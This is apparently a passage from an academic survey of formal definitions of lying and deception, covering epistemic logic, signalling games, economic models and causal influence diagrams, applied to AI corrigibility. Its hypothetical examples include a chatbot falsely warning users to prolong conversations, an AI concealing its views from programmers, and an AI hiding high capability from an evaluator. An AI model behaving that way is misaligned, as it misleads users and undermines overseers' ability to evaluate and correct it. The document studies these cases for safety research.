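Suppose the user can rule out neither F nor T but finds F more plausible, so she believes that her work is safe. When the chatbot announces p, she finds it most plausible that the chatbot is truthful, then that it is bluffing, and then that it is lying. This ranking takes priority over her earlier one. T fits with a truthful chatbot and F with a lying one, so T becomes more plausible than F, and she believes p without contradicting herself. She still considers F possible, so she can return to her old belief if she gets proof that her work is safe. If she could have ruled out T from the start,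 only F would remain, and she would recognise the lie.

Hearers with plausibility orderings are still very trusting. If the chatbot contradicted itself in every other message, a user who could rule out neither world would change her mind each time. Van Ditmarsch's hearers can detect lies, but they do not trust the liar any less afterwards. By contrast, *On the Logic of Lying* analyses games such as Liar's Dice, in which players never believe what their opponents claim.

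### Adding intentions

Other logicians define dishonesty without modelling how the hearer's beliefs change. They add the operators C_ij p, "i communicates p to j", and I_i p, "i intends that p". In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) interpret these operators in the same way as belief, so I_i p is true if p holds in every world compatible with i's intentions. Intentions must be consistent, and agents know what they do and do not intend.

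*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) surveys the definitions that result. Martin Caminada's 2009 definition of lying requires only that the speaker make a statement he believes is false. *A logical account of lying* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010) also requires that he intend a hearer to believe it. An estate agent who jokingly names an absurd price is lying by the first definition but not the second, because he does not intend the customer to believe him. The table also includes Barry O'Neill's 2003 definition of deception. The symbol ∧ means "and".

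| Notion | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | C_i p ∧ B_i ¬p | Caminada |
| Lie | C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p | Sakama, Caminada and Herzig |
| Bullshit | C_i p ∧ ¬B_i p ∧ ¬B_i ¬p | Caminada |
| Intentional bullshit | C_ij p ∧ ¬B_i p ∧ ¬B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p | Sakama, Caminada and Herzig |
| Deception | I_i B_j p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ B_j p | O'Neill |

*Bullshit*, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, has the same belief condition as van Ditmarsch's bluffing. A consultant whose fee depends on the length of his report might fill it with claims he knows nothing about. This is bullshit, but it isn't intentional bullshit, because he doesn't care whether the client believes the claims. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations could easily produce the same kind of bullshit.

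The 2010 paper also defines deception, but without requiring it to succeed. The definition fits Mary, who tells her boyfriend that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks (m) so that he will conclude that she has not seen him (p). In full, the definition requires that:

- Mary tells her boyfriend m, which she believes and intends him to believe;
- she believes that he will infer p from m unless he already believes ¬p;
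- she believes that he does not already believe ¬p;
- she believes ¬p and intends him to believe p.

The formula can be true even if the boyfriend isn't fooled, so it describes an attempt to deceive. It excludes outright lies, since Mary must believe m, and deception without a message, such as packing a bag to fool a thief. Heidenreich reports that Sakama later used the same formula to define half-truths, which it fits better than deception.

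O'Neill's formula requires the hearer to believe p, but it does not require the deceiver to have caused that belief. Heidenreich imagines an estate agent who dresses as an expert to hide his inexperience, and a customer who believes he is an expert only because a friend vouched for him. This case satisfies the formula, although the agent's clothes had no effect on the customer's belief. The formula also does not require p to be false. If the agent wrongly believed p to be false, he could "deceive" the customer into a true belief.

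Heidenreich checks each definition against conditions drawn from the philosophical literature. Only the 2010 definition of lying meets all of its conditions, and no definition of deception does. The conditions are open to dispute, however, because philosophers define these concepts in different ways. *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) formalises twelve philosophical definitions of lying alone.

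### Causing false beliefs and allowing them

Some logicians use an operator E_i, "i brings it about that", to say that the deceiver is responsible for the hearer's belief. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) uses it to formalise a classification from *The intent to deceive* (Chisholm and Feehan, 1977), and adds a second operator F_i, "i lets it remain the case that". In each of the eight types, the deceiver believes ¬p and either says p or fails to say ¬p, with one of four effects. In the examples below, p is again the false claim that closing the window deletes the user's work.

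| Effect on the user | Formula | The chatbot says p | The chatbot does not say ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | E_i B_j p | It tells her that her work will be lost, and she believes it | She misreads an icon, and it does not correct her |
| Keeps a false belief | F_i B_j p | It confirms what she already feared | It leaves her fear alone |
| Loses a true belief | E_i ¬B_j ¬p | She was sure her work was safe, but now has doubts | Her doubts grow, and it does not reassure her |
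| Remains without a true belief | F_i ¬B_j ¬p | Its claim stops her looking up the answer | It never mentions that her work is safe |

All eight types can occur with or without the intention I_i B_j p. This formula fits a chatbot that intends the user to believe p, but I_i ¬B_j ¬p would be more accurate for one that intends only to keep her unsure. Sakama and Caminada define *withholding information* separately, as believing ¬p and intending the hearer to believe p while not telling her ¬p.

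The link between what the chatbot says and its effect must be causal. In classical logic, "if the chatbot says p, the user comes to believe it" would be true even of a chatbot that said nothing. Sakama and Caminada describe their account as *nonmonotonic* causal reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, one might conclude that the chatbot's claim will convince the user, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that she wrote the software.

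Van Ditmarsch holds that silence can be a lie when everyone knows the rules of communication, although philosophers commonly hold that an omission is not a lie. For example, if everyone knows that a chatbot always warns users before they lose their work, then saying nothing tells them that their work is safe.

### Misdirecting attention

A magician can deceive an audience without saying anything false. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) extends epistemic logic to such cases by separating what agents observe from what they believe. Someone lost in thought at a window may see a car go by without forming a belief about it, and someone can believe that a car crashed without having seen it. Failing to observe that p also differs from observing that ¬p.

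In the French Drop, a magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right while hiding it in her left palm. Icard and Fervari call the fake pass *simulation*, because it shows the audience something false. They call the hiding *dissimulation*, because it keeps the audience from seeing something true. A program might likewise simulate by displaying a stop button that does nothing, or dissimulate by hiding the real one behind another window. Dissimulation in this sense requires an act of concealment, unlike the silence in Chisholm and Feehan's omissions.

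### Logical omniscience

By axiom K, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. They also believe every logical truth, since these hold in all possible worlds. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*, and it rules out some common kinds of deception. Suppose two clauses of a contract together impose a fee. A logically omniscient reader who believes both clauses also believes there is a fee, so nobody can deceive her by scattering the information through a long document.

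Omniscience also makes some honest mistakes look like lies. Suppose a chatbot believes that the program saves work automatically, and that work saved automatically survives when the window closes. By axiom K, it believes that the user's work is safe. If it tells her that her work will be lost, the logic counts this as a lie, even if the chatbot has never put the two beliefs together. Van Ditmarsch accepts this limitation and notes that the logic also ignores the effort of keeping track of which lies one has told to whom.

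In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, communication has the same property, so someone who communicates p also communicates everything that p implies. Every agent always communicates every logical truth to everyone else, even when silent, and nobody can communicate a contradiction, even as a lie. Sakama and colleagues regard logical omniscience as a basic difficulty with possible-worlds models and leave it unsolved.

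### Intention as a primitive notion

The intention operator illustrates Ward and colleagues' objection that these logics take intention as primitive. Its axioms constrain how intentions fit together, but whoever builds the model must decide which worlds are compatible with an agent's intentions. Given a trained chatbot and all its conversations, the logic provides no way to find out whether I_i B_j p is true. Ward and colleagues' definition at least comes with a behavioural test. The operator E_i raises a similar problem, because it assumes the causal relation that a causal model would be used to work out.

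Ward and colleagues' other complaint, that these logics are hard to combine with statistical learning, is also fair. In van Ditmarsch's logics, a hearer either believes a lie completely or does not believe it at all, and repeating the lie does not make her more confident. A system trained on data will often have something closer to degrees of confidence. But the causal definition of deception is not clearly better on this point, because it uses behavioural belief, which has no degrees either. The advantage of the causal framework is that its models already contain probabilities and can represent how a system learns.

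One argument for epistemic logic is that it separates attempted deception from successful deception. Its formula for lying requires that i intend j to believe p (I_i B_j p), but not that j believe p (B_j p). The formula therefore covers failed attempts, which the criteria for corrigibility also forbid but the causal definition of deception does not cover.

The other advantage of epistemic logic is that it can express nested beliefs. O'Neill's account of lying requires I_i B_j B_i p, meaning that the liar intends the hearer to believe that the liar believes p. Heidenreich counts this as a flaw, because a liar normally wants the hearer to believe p itself. But O'Neill's version may better fit an AI system that conceals its views from its programmers. Such a system might only need the programmers to believe that it thinks its new design is safe, whether or not they believe the design is safe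 themselves. The causal definition cannot express this directly, because its propositions are about the values of variables, not about what other agents believe.

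## Deception and control measured by information

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception using only the probabilities of different states of the world, the signals sent in each state, and the resulting payoffs. He leaves out beliefs and intentions because insects mislead their predators and prey, and even bacteria, which nobody thinks have intentions, send signals.

### Skyrms's definition

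In a *sender-receiver game*, the sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both payoffs depend on the state and the act. A signal carries information about a state if it changes that state's probability. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, gives Skyrms's measure of the information in a signal M in favour of a state S:

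> log₂ P(S | M) − log₂ P(S)

The information a signal carries about a state S is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability of S after the signal and its probability before. A signal that doubles the probability of S carries one bit in favour of S, and a signal that halves it carries minus one bit. The full content of the signal is a list of these values, one for each state.

A signal is *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. It is deception if senders send it systematically and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

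In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis turn one of Skyrms's games into a story about a simple animal species. A female is equally likely to be land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic. She signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff first and the male's second.

| Female's type | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
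| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose land-dwelling and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal does best to choose the beach, which guarantees him a payoff of 8, because land or water would give him only an even chance of 10.

In a second arrangement, land-dwelling females signal "land" seven times in nine and "amphibious" otherwise, while amphibious females signal "amphibious" seven times in nine and "land" otherwise. Aquatic females still have their own signal. A male who receives "land" again chooses the beach, because going to the land would earn him only 7.8 on average. The table shows his probabilities after each signal, with the information in bits in brackets.

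| Signal | Land-dwelling | Amphibious | Aquatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shared signal | 1/2 (+0.58) | 1/2 (+0.58) | 0 (−∞) |
| "Land" | 7/9 (+1.22) | 2/9 (−0.58) | 0 (−∞) |

When an amphibious female sends the shared signal, it makes both her true type and a false one more likely, so Skyrms counts it as misinformation. To find out who benefits, he compares the payoffs with what each animal would get if the male knew her type. The male would then choose the water, giving her 2 and himself 10. With the shared signal, she gets 10 and he gets 8, so she deceives him. She also deceives him if she signals "land", which has the same effect on their payoffs.

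### Learning something and being misled

Fallis and Lewis accept that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that benefits its sender, but they argue that Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probabilities change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as the male's do after the shared signal. You have learned where the ball isn't, and nobody has misled you. Skyrms's test still counts this as misleading, because one of the two remaining cups is also empty and the probability you assign to the ball being under it has risen.

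Under Skyrms's test, two misleading signals can also combine to be helpful. Suppose three states are equally likely and the first is true. One signal raises the probabilities of the first two states to 2/5 each and lowers the third to 1/5. It is misleading because it makes the second state, which is false, more likely. A later signal changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and is misleading because it makes the third state, also false, more likely. Together, the signals have made the true state more likely and both false states less likely.

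Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The Brier score, one measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. If the female is amphibious, the male starts with a score of 0.67. Only "land" is misleading, because it raises the score to 1.21, whereas the shared signal lowers it to 0.50.

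Philosophers disagree about the right measure, and the choice can affect whether a signal counts as making the receiver's beliefs more or less accurate. For example, suppose a signal changes the receiver's probabilities for three states from (0.40, 0.60, 0) to (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) when the first state is true. The Brier score improves because the receiver puts less weight on a single false state. But a logarithmic score gets worse because it depends only on the probability of the true state, which falls. The proposed measures agree about both signals in the mating game.

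The repair also weakens a conclusion Skyrms drew from his definition. Kant claimed that universal deception is impossible, but Skyrms offered a variant of this game in which every signal is deceptive at equilibrium. Fallis replies in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that these signals only leave receivers less well informed than they could have been. He adds that universal deception is still possible in Chisholm and Feehan's wider sense, which includes keeping someone from learning the truth.

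### Fireflies and mimicry

The repaired definition has trouble with one of Skyrms's own examples. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, then eat the males that respond. When this mimicry was new, the signal made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. At equilibrium, the males' probabilities already allow for mimics. The signal then raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator by the same factor, and rules out only the possibility that neither is there. Like the empty cup, the signal makes the males' probabilities more accurate.

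Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that the mimic is sneaky but not deceptive. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a lie stops being a lie once everyone has allowed for the chance of it. That is hard to accept here, because the male still gets eaten. Fallis and Lewis later changed their account of signal content in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, so that mimicry counts as misleading the receiver.

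Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, define deception by its function instead. A trait is deceptive if its function is to put the receiver in the state that the real thing would produce, but with false content, by partially copying the real thing. The firefly's signal meets this definition however common mimics become. So does a stick insect's body, which isn't a signal. However, the definition again requires the receiver to represent something, though only in a minimal sense, a requirement Skyrms had avoided.

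### What counts as a benefit

Skyrms's condition that the sender benefits is meant to separate deception from accident, because a benefit gives senders a reason to keep using a misleading signal. Fallis and Lewis argue that his way of measuring the benefit doesn't guarantee such a reason. In another version of the mating game, an amphibious female gets a payoff of 4 on land, 0 in the water and 12 on the beach. Her false signal sends the male to the land, where she gets 4 instead of the 0 she would get if he knew her type, so Skyrms counts her as benefiting. But she also has an uninformative signal that brings the male to the beach and gives her 12. Given how often she uses each signal, her average payoff is 4.5. The false signal's payoff of 4 is below that average, so natural selection would make the signal rarer.

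Skyrms's test can also miss a real benefit to the sender. In a third game, amphibious females would get 10 if the male knew their type, but the species has only two signals and neither identifies them. The false signal earns them 5 and the true one 2. Selection therefore favours the false signal, even though its sender would do better if the male knew her type. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the benefit should be one that explains why the signal persists or spreads. The corresponding test for a trained chatbot is whether training makes the misleading message more frequent.

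They would also drop the requirement that the receiver is harmed. That requirement excludes white lies told for the hearer's own good, and it does not help explain why the sender misleads. Skyrms himself thought it mattered little. It matters more for corrigibility, because Soares and colleagues forbid an agent to deceive its programmers whether or not the deception harms them. If the definition required harm, an AI system could mislead its programmers to protect them from a mistake without counting as deceiving them.

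Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a different test in his 2011 review of *Signals*, under which a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the arrangement between sender and receiver by becoming more common. This fits the idea that lying works only while it is fairly rare. But in the second arrangement above, amphibious females could signal "land" every time and males would still choose the beach. If amphibious females instead honestly signalled "amphibious" more than eight times in nine, males would switch to the water. Fallis and Lewis therefore argue that a signal can be deceptive without undermining the arrangement, and can undermine it without being deceptive. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), also by Martínez, had already described games where deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information, though Fallis and Lewis dispute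 one of his examples.

### Fair arrangements with deceptive signals

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez questions whether signals should be judged individually. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly designing a channel from states to acts, and asks how well the channel serves each of them. In the mating game, the arrangement with a shared signal gives females an average payoff of 10 and males 8.7. In another equilibrium, land-dwelling females have their own signal and the other two types share one. Males then choose land or water, which gives females 4.7 and males 10.

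A fully cooperative design team might choose a point halfway between these, with averages of 7.3 for females and 9.3 for males. It could do this by having land-dwelling females signal "beach" 70% of the time and amphibious females 30% of the time. Each type otherwise reveals itself, and males do as the signals suggest. The signal "beach" lowers the probability that the female is amphibious from 1/3 to 0.3. An amphibious female who sends it therefore misleads the male, according to Skyrms and also to Fallis and Lewis, even though the arrangement is a fair compromise.

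Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation, because the receiver also has power: it can refuse to choose certain acts. If the sender manipulates the receiver in the equilibrium that suits females best, the receiver must manipulate the sender in the one that suits males best.

But a fair arrangement can still mislead someone on a particular occasion. The causal definition of deception also applies to particular settings, so an arrangement that serves both sides well on average could still involve deception under that definition. Martínez's argument is a stronger objection to treating every deceptive signal as exploitation.

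### Lying, deception and damage in economics

Economists have used similar games to separate lying from deception. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) assumes that each message has an accepted meaning, such as "the state is one of these". A message is a lie if the true state is not among those it names. Like Caminada's, this definition doesn't require the speaker to intend the hearer to believe anything. Sobel's sender observes the state, so a sender who sends a false message also believes it is false.

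Deception depends on how the receiver interprets messages. Let μ(· | m) stand for the receiver's probabilities after message m. The message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n that would not have ruled out the true state, such that

> μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

for some p below 1 and some distribution ρ that gives the true state no probability. In other words, m leaves the receiver with what n would have told it, diluted with something completely false.

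Suppose an amphibious female signals "land" in the second arrangement above. The male's probabilities become (7/9, 2/9, 0), whereas "amphibious" would have made them (2/9, 7/9, 0). The first set is 2/7 of the second plus 5/7 of (1, 0, 0), the false certainty that she lives on land, so the signal is deceptive. The shared signal in the first arrangement is not deceptive, because the only other signal would have made the male certain that she was aquatic. But if she had a signal that reliably identified her type, sending the shared signal instead would be deceptive.

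Withholding information is therefore deceptive only if the sender could have given it. A chatbot that never mentions its stop command may deceive its user if it could have told her about the command in one sentence. Sobel rejects the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline partly because deception could then be unavoidable in some situations. Under his definition, a sender with a finite set of messages always has one that doesn't deceive.

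Lies need not deceive under these definitions. If everyone who writes a letter of recommendation exaggerates and every reader allows for this, the letters contain lies but readers can still form accurate beliefs. A true statement can also deceive, as Mary's answer about her ex did. Sobel treats harm separately as *damage*, which occurs when another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines combine deception and harm by requiring a deceptive practice to have a material effect on consumers.

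Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) define deception differently in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. They study network security using a sender with two possible types and two messages. A message is deceptive if it doesn't match the sender's type, which Sobel would call lying. If both types always send the same message, the receiver learns nothing from it, but one type still counts as deceptive in their model.

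### Penalising lies and penalising deception

A regulator, or a developer training a chatbot, might penalise false statements or the false beliefs that statements produce. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, put both penalties in one model. A job applicant knows her ability s, but her grades and other credentials show s + x, where x is the extent to which they flatter her. She submits a report r, and the employer estimates her ability as P(r). If she knows her ability exactly, her utility is

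> P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − s)².

The first term means that she wants the employer to think highly of her. The *lying cost* c penalises reports that differ from her credentials, and the *deception cost* e penalises a gap between the employer's estimate and her ability. If her credentials overstate her ability, reporting them exactly avoids the lying cost but may incur the deception cost.

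The table uses Bertomeu and Cheynel's equilibrium formulas for a case in which x varies as much as ability does. "Exaggeration" is how far reports exceed the applicants' credentials on average. The last column gives the share of the variation in ability that the employer can recover.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Exaggeration | Variation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 52% |
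| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 99% |

A high lying cost makes applicants stick to their credentials, including the misleading part. With a lower lying cost, they exaggerate more but also correct for x, and the employer can subtract the predictable exaggeration. As the lying cost approaches zero, the employer learns almost everything, but the exaggeration and its cost to applicants grow without limit. A high deception cost with a moderate lying cost achieves nearly the same accuracy with much less exaggeration.

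Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an extra penalty for reports that are both untruthful and deceptive. Combined with a large deception cost, this penalty can keep the applicant's overall cost small.

These results apply to equilibria in which reports and estimates follow linear rules, and they assume the employer knows the applicant's incentives. Someone using an unfamiliar chatbot may not know how much it exaggerates, so its false statements could mislead her more than they would mislead the employer. The deception cost is also harder to apply, because a developer has to measure what the user came to believe as well as what the chatbot said.

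### What these definitions leave out

Because these definitions don't mention intentions, an analyst can apply them to any system whose signals, states and payoffs can be listed. They can also represent small changes in confidence, which behavioural belief and standard epistemic logic cannot. The analyst still has to choose the states and decide what the receiver's probabilities are. If the receiver is a person, those probabilities are the receiver's degrees of belief, so the definition still ascribes mental states to the receiver, though not to the sender.

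Information-based definitions can fail to distinguish intended effects from accidental ones. For example, a chatbot may falsely warn departing users that they will lose their work, either to keep them talking or by mistake. If training rewards longer conversations and users lose out by staying, both warnings meet Skyrms's conditions for deception. Ward and colleagues' definition could distinguish them by whether the chatbot would still send the warning if users were certain to stay anyway.

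The probabilistic definitions also exclude failed attempts to deceive, since a user who ignores the warning doesn't change her probabilities. In the war game, a signaller that always defends gives its target no information, so it never deceives under Skyrms's test.

### Control as the capacity of a channel

Information theory can also describe control. Martínez measures a channel's rate by its *mutual information*, which is how much one learns on average about one end by observing the other. When two of the three types of female share a signal, the channel from a female's type to the male's act carries 0.92 bits. Identifying three equally likely types without error would take 1.58 bits. A channel's *capacity* is the most mutual information it can have under any way of choosing its inputs.

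*Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states of the world. An agent has more empowerment if its actions can reliably bring about many different results. Alex Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* applies a related idea to human correction by measuring how much a human's actions can change an AI system's later policy. Like Skyrms's definition, these measures don't depend on what the system believes or intends.

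Capacity does not depend on whether the influence has the intended effect. Relabelling the outputs of a channel leaves its mutual information unchanged, so a system that always did the opposite of what it was told could score as highly as an obedient one. A person could still control the reversed system, but only if they had worked out the pattern.

Capacity also concerns what a human could do, regardless of what she actually does. In the earlier example, a chatbot talks its user out of asking it to stop. If it would still obey the request, and the analyst counts making the request as one of her available actions, the channel remains open and its capacity may be just as high as before. The chatbot could even give her false reasons to stay without reducing that capacity. A high capacity for correction therefore does not rule out deception, because the human may keep all her influence over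 the system while holding false beliefs about when to use it.

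## Adding beliefs about beliefs to causal models

In a standard causal game, all the agents know which game they are playing, know that the others know it, and so on. An agent may not know particular facts, just as the target in the war game doesn't know the signaller's strength. But it cannot be wrong about what another agent observes, wants or believes. Standard causal games therefore cannot represent some familiar kinds of deception, such as the double bluff, in which someone tells the truth and expects the hearer to disbelieve it.

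Epistemic logic, by contrast, expresses nested beliefs easily but has no detailed account of what causes them. Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by adding beliefs to causal games, and others by adding causes to epistemic logic.

### The evaluation game

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) starts from the causal approach. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has the same decisions, utilities and information links as a structural causal game, but it describes each variable with probabilities instead of equations, and its arrows need not represent causes.

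In the main example, a human evaluates an AI system and decides whether to deploy it. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI observes its capability and reports "high" or "low". It gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 if she does not.

The human is testing for honesty and sees both the AI's true capability and its report. She gains 1 by deploying an AI that reported truthfully, loses 5 by deploying one that did not, and gets 0 if she does not deploy. But the AI thinks this is a test for dangerous capabilities. It believes that the human sees only its report, gains 1 by deploying an AI with low capability, and loses 5 by deploying one with high capability.

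In the game the AI imagines, it can safely report "low" every time. The human then learns nothing from the report, so deploying the AI is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to her, and she deploys it. She would do better to refuse if the probability of high capability were above 1/6. In the actual game, she compares the report with what she can see and deploys the AI only if they match.

| AI's capability | AI's report | What the AI expects | What happens |
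|---|---|---|---|
| Low (probability 0.9) | "Low", which is true | Human deploys it: +1 | Human deploys it: +1 |
| High (probability 0.1) | "Low", which is false | Human deploys it: +1 | Human refuses: −1 |

The concealment therefore fails in the only case where there is something to conceal. The AI expects a utility of 1 but gets 0.8 on average, and it would have got 1 by being honest.

These two policies are not a Nash equilibrium of either game. In the actual game, the AI could do better by admitting to high capability. In the imagined game, the human cannot follow her policy, because it requires comparing the report with a capability she does not see. An analyst would predict an honest AI from the actual game alone and successful concealment from the imagined game alone.

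### Models that contain beliefs about models

An incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID, represents both games at once. It consists of the agents, a set of *subjective models*, and a label saying which model is correct. Each subjective model S contains a game and, for each agent i, a probability distribution P_i^S over the whole set of models. The evaluation game needs only two models:

| Model | Game | Human is certain of | AI is certain of |
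|---|---|---|---|
| S^H (correct) | Honesty test | S^H | S^A |
| S^A | Capability test | S^A | S^A |

We can read nested beliefs off the table by following each belief to the row for the model it refers to. In the correct model, the AI is certain of S^A, and in S^A the human is certain of S^A too. The AI therefore believes that the human believes she is testing for capability. The human is certain of S^H, where the AI is certain of S^A, so she knows that the AI has misunderstood. The table's two rows are enough to work out beliefs nested to any depth. The possible-worlds tables for the chatbot's lie work the same way, but without probabilities.

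The beliefs must satisfy a *coherence condition*, for every agent i and every model S:

> P_i^S({S′ : P_i^{S′} = P_i^S}) = 1

Under this condition, an agent is certain about what its own beliefs are. The condition plays the same role as axioms 4 and 5 in epistemic logic. The beliefs need not be true, and here the AI assigns the correct model a probability of zero.

Economists usually add a stronger assumption, which goes back to John Harsanyi. They suppose that all the agents started with the same probabilities, called a *common prior*, and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. If p is the common prior, then for every agent i and model S′:

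> p(S′) = Σ_S P_i^S(S′) p(S)

In the evaluation game, the AI gives S^H zero probability in both models, so if the agents had a common prior p, p(S^H) would have to be zero. But the human is certain of S^H, and no evidence could have raised her belief from zero. The agents therefore cannot have a common prior. Networks of influence diagrams, an earlier formalism, also modeled beliefs about beliefs, but they assumed a common prior and so could not represent this misunderstanding.

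### Predicting what mistaken agents will do

Game theorists often represent a game as a tree of possible moves, called an *extensive-form game*. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs can represent the same situations as extensive-form games with incomplete information and no common prior. They give a translation in each direction that preserves every agent's expected utility according to its own beliefs. The diagrams therefore add no expressive power, though they are more compact than game trees and show which variables depend on which. The translations also imply that a finite II-MAID has at least one Nash equilibrium if its agents never forget what they have seen or done.

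Nash equilibrium is too permissive here. A policy in an II-MAID covers every game in the set, including games that exist only in another agent's beliefs. The human is certain that she is in the honesty test, so she expects her policy for the capability test to make no difference. She could act at random there and still be playing a best response. But the AI believes it is in the capability test, so it responds to this arbitrary part of her policy.

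If the imagined human ignores the report and tosses a coin, all reports are equally good for the AI, so concealment, honesty and constant boasting are each part of some Nash equilibrium. Foxabbott and colleagues object that the AI has no reason to expect such a human. The AI believes that she shares its view of the test, and on that view she should deploy it if it always reports "low". Nash equilibrium only requires each agent to respond well to the others' policies, whether or not it regards those policies as reasonable.

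Their alternative is the *recursive best response*, which cuts off beliefs about beliefs at a finite depth and works upwards. For the evaluation game, they assume the AI thinks the human expects truthful reports.

1. If reports were truthful, the human in the imagined game would do best to deploy the AI only when it reported "low".
2. The AI's best response to that human is to report "low" every time.
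3. The actual human anticipates this, sees the true capability, and deploys the AI only if its report is true.

This gives the expected result, in which the AI tries to hide a high capability and fails. But the result depends on the starting assumption. If the AI thought the human expected random reports, then in step 1 she would learn nothing from them and deploy every AI, for an average gain of 0.4. The AI would then have no reason to prefer concealment to honesty, and the method would not predict which it chose. Anyone applying the method to trained systems would have to justify both the depth and the starting assumption.

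### Deception in the game an agent thinks it is playing

Foxabbott and colleagues do not define deception, but one of them, Ward, co-wrote *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* with Toni and Belardinelli. That paper presents its causal definition as a functional definition for learning agents. By that definition, the AI in the evaluation game does not deceive anyone, because the human can see the AI's capability and never has a false belief about it.

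The definition gives a different result in the game that the AI imagines, where all the conditions for deception are met. Suppose the AI's capability is high. Honesty would earn it an average of 0.8, or 1 if the human were certain to deploy it when its capability was high. Concealment also earns 1, so the AI intends to cause the human to deploy it. The imagined human acts as though she had observed low capability, so she has a false behavioural belief. The AI reports "low" whatever its capability, so by the same behavioural test it does not hold that belief itself.

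This suggests defining attempted deception as follows: an agent attempts to deceive someone if it would be deceiving them in the game it believes it is playing. The causal approach has lacked such a definition, and the criteria for corrigibility require one. To complete this definition, we would have to decide how much probability an agent must give to the games where it succeeds, since it may be unsure which game it is in. We would also need a model with equations instead of the probabilities in a MAID, because the definition of intention fixes outcomes in particular settings.

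The two frameworks also use different notions of belief. Behavioural belief depends on how an agent acts, whereas an II-MAID assigns each agent its probabilities. The same behaviour can fit several assignments. For example, an AI that understood the honesty test, but thought the human would deploy it whatever it said, might also report "low" every time. An evaluator who saw only the reports could not tell this AI from one that was trying to hide something.

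A more basic limitation is that an II-MAID takes agents' beliefs about the game as given. The AI's belief about what the human is testing is not a variable in either diagram, so no arrow can lead to it from anyone's decision. If the human had deliberately misled the AI about the purpose of the test, the II-MAID would represent the AI's false belief but not that she caused it.

### Adding knowledge to causal models

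Logicians have approached the problem from the other direction. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *epistemic causal model*, which has one set of structural equations and a set of *valuations*. Each valuation gives every variable a value that fits the equations, and the set contains the possibilities that an agent cannot rule out.

In their example, Billie can see a button and a sprinkler, but not the circuit breaker between them. The sprinkler runs if and only if the button is down and the circuit is closed. The circuit is currently closed, but the button is up, so the sprinkler is off. Because the sprinkler would be off either way, Billie considers two valuations possible, one with the circuit closed and one with it open.

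To work out what would happen if someone pushed the button, we make the intervention in both valuations. The sprinkler starts in the first but not in the second. "If the button were down, the sprinkler would be running" is therefore true, but Billie does not know it, because knowledge requires truth in every valuation. Barbero and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for this logic. The axiom that connects causation with knowledge is

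> [X = x] K φ ↔ K [X = x] φ

where K means "the agent knows that" and [X = x] means "if X were set to x". What an agent would know after an intervention is exactly what she already knows about its effects.

This suits someone who is only thinking through an experiment. If Billie actually pushed the button and saw the sprinkler start, she would learn that the circuit was closed, which the axiom does not allow. In *Observing Interventions*, Barbero, Schulz and colleagues (2021) take a first step towards a logic that covers learning from experiments.

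The axiom is also a poor fit for modelling deception, because deceivers usually hide what they do. Suppose a saboteur secretly opens the circuit. In the original logic, this intervention sets the circuit to "open" in every valuation, so Billie immediately knows about it. Barbero and colleagues point out that this assumption is less plausible when we reason about somebody else's knowledge, but they set the problem aside because their models contain only one agent, and leave a version with several agents to future work.

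These models cannot represent the evaluation game for two other reasons. All the valuations obey the same equations, so an agent cannot be wrong about the causal laws, whereas the AI is wrong about the structure of the game. And K stands for knowledge, which has to be true, so no agent in the model can have the false belief that deception requires.

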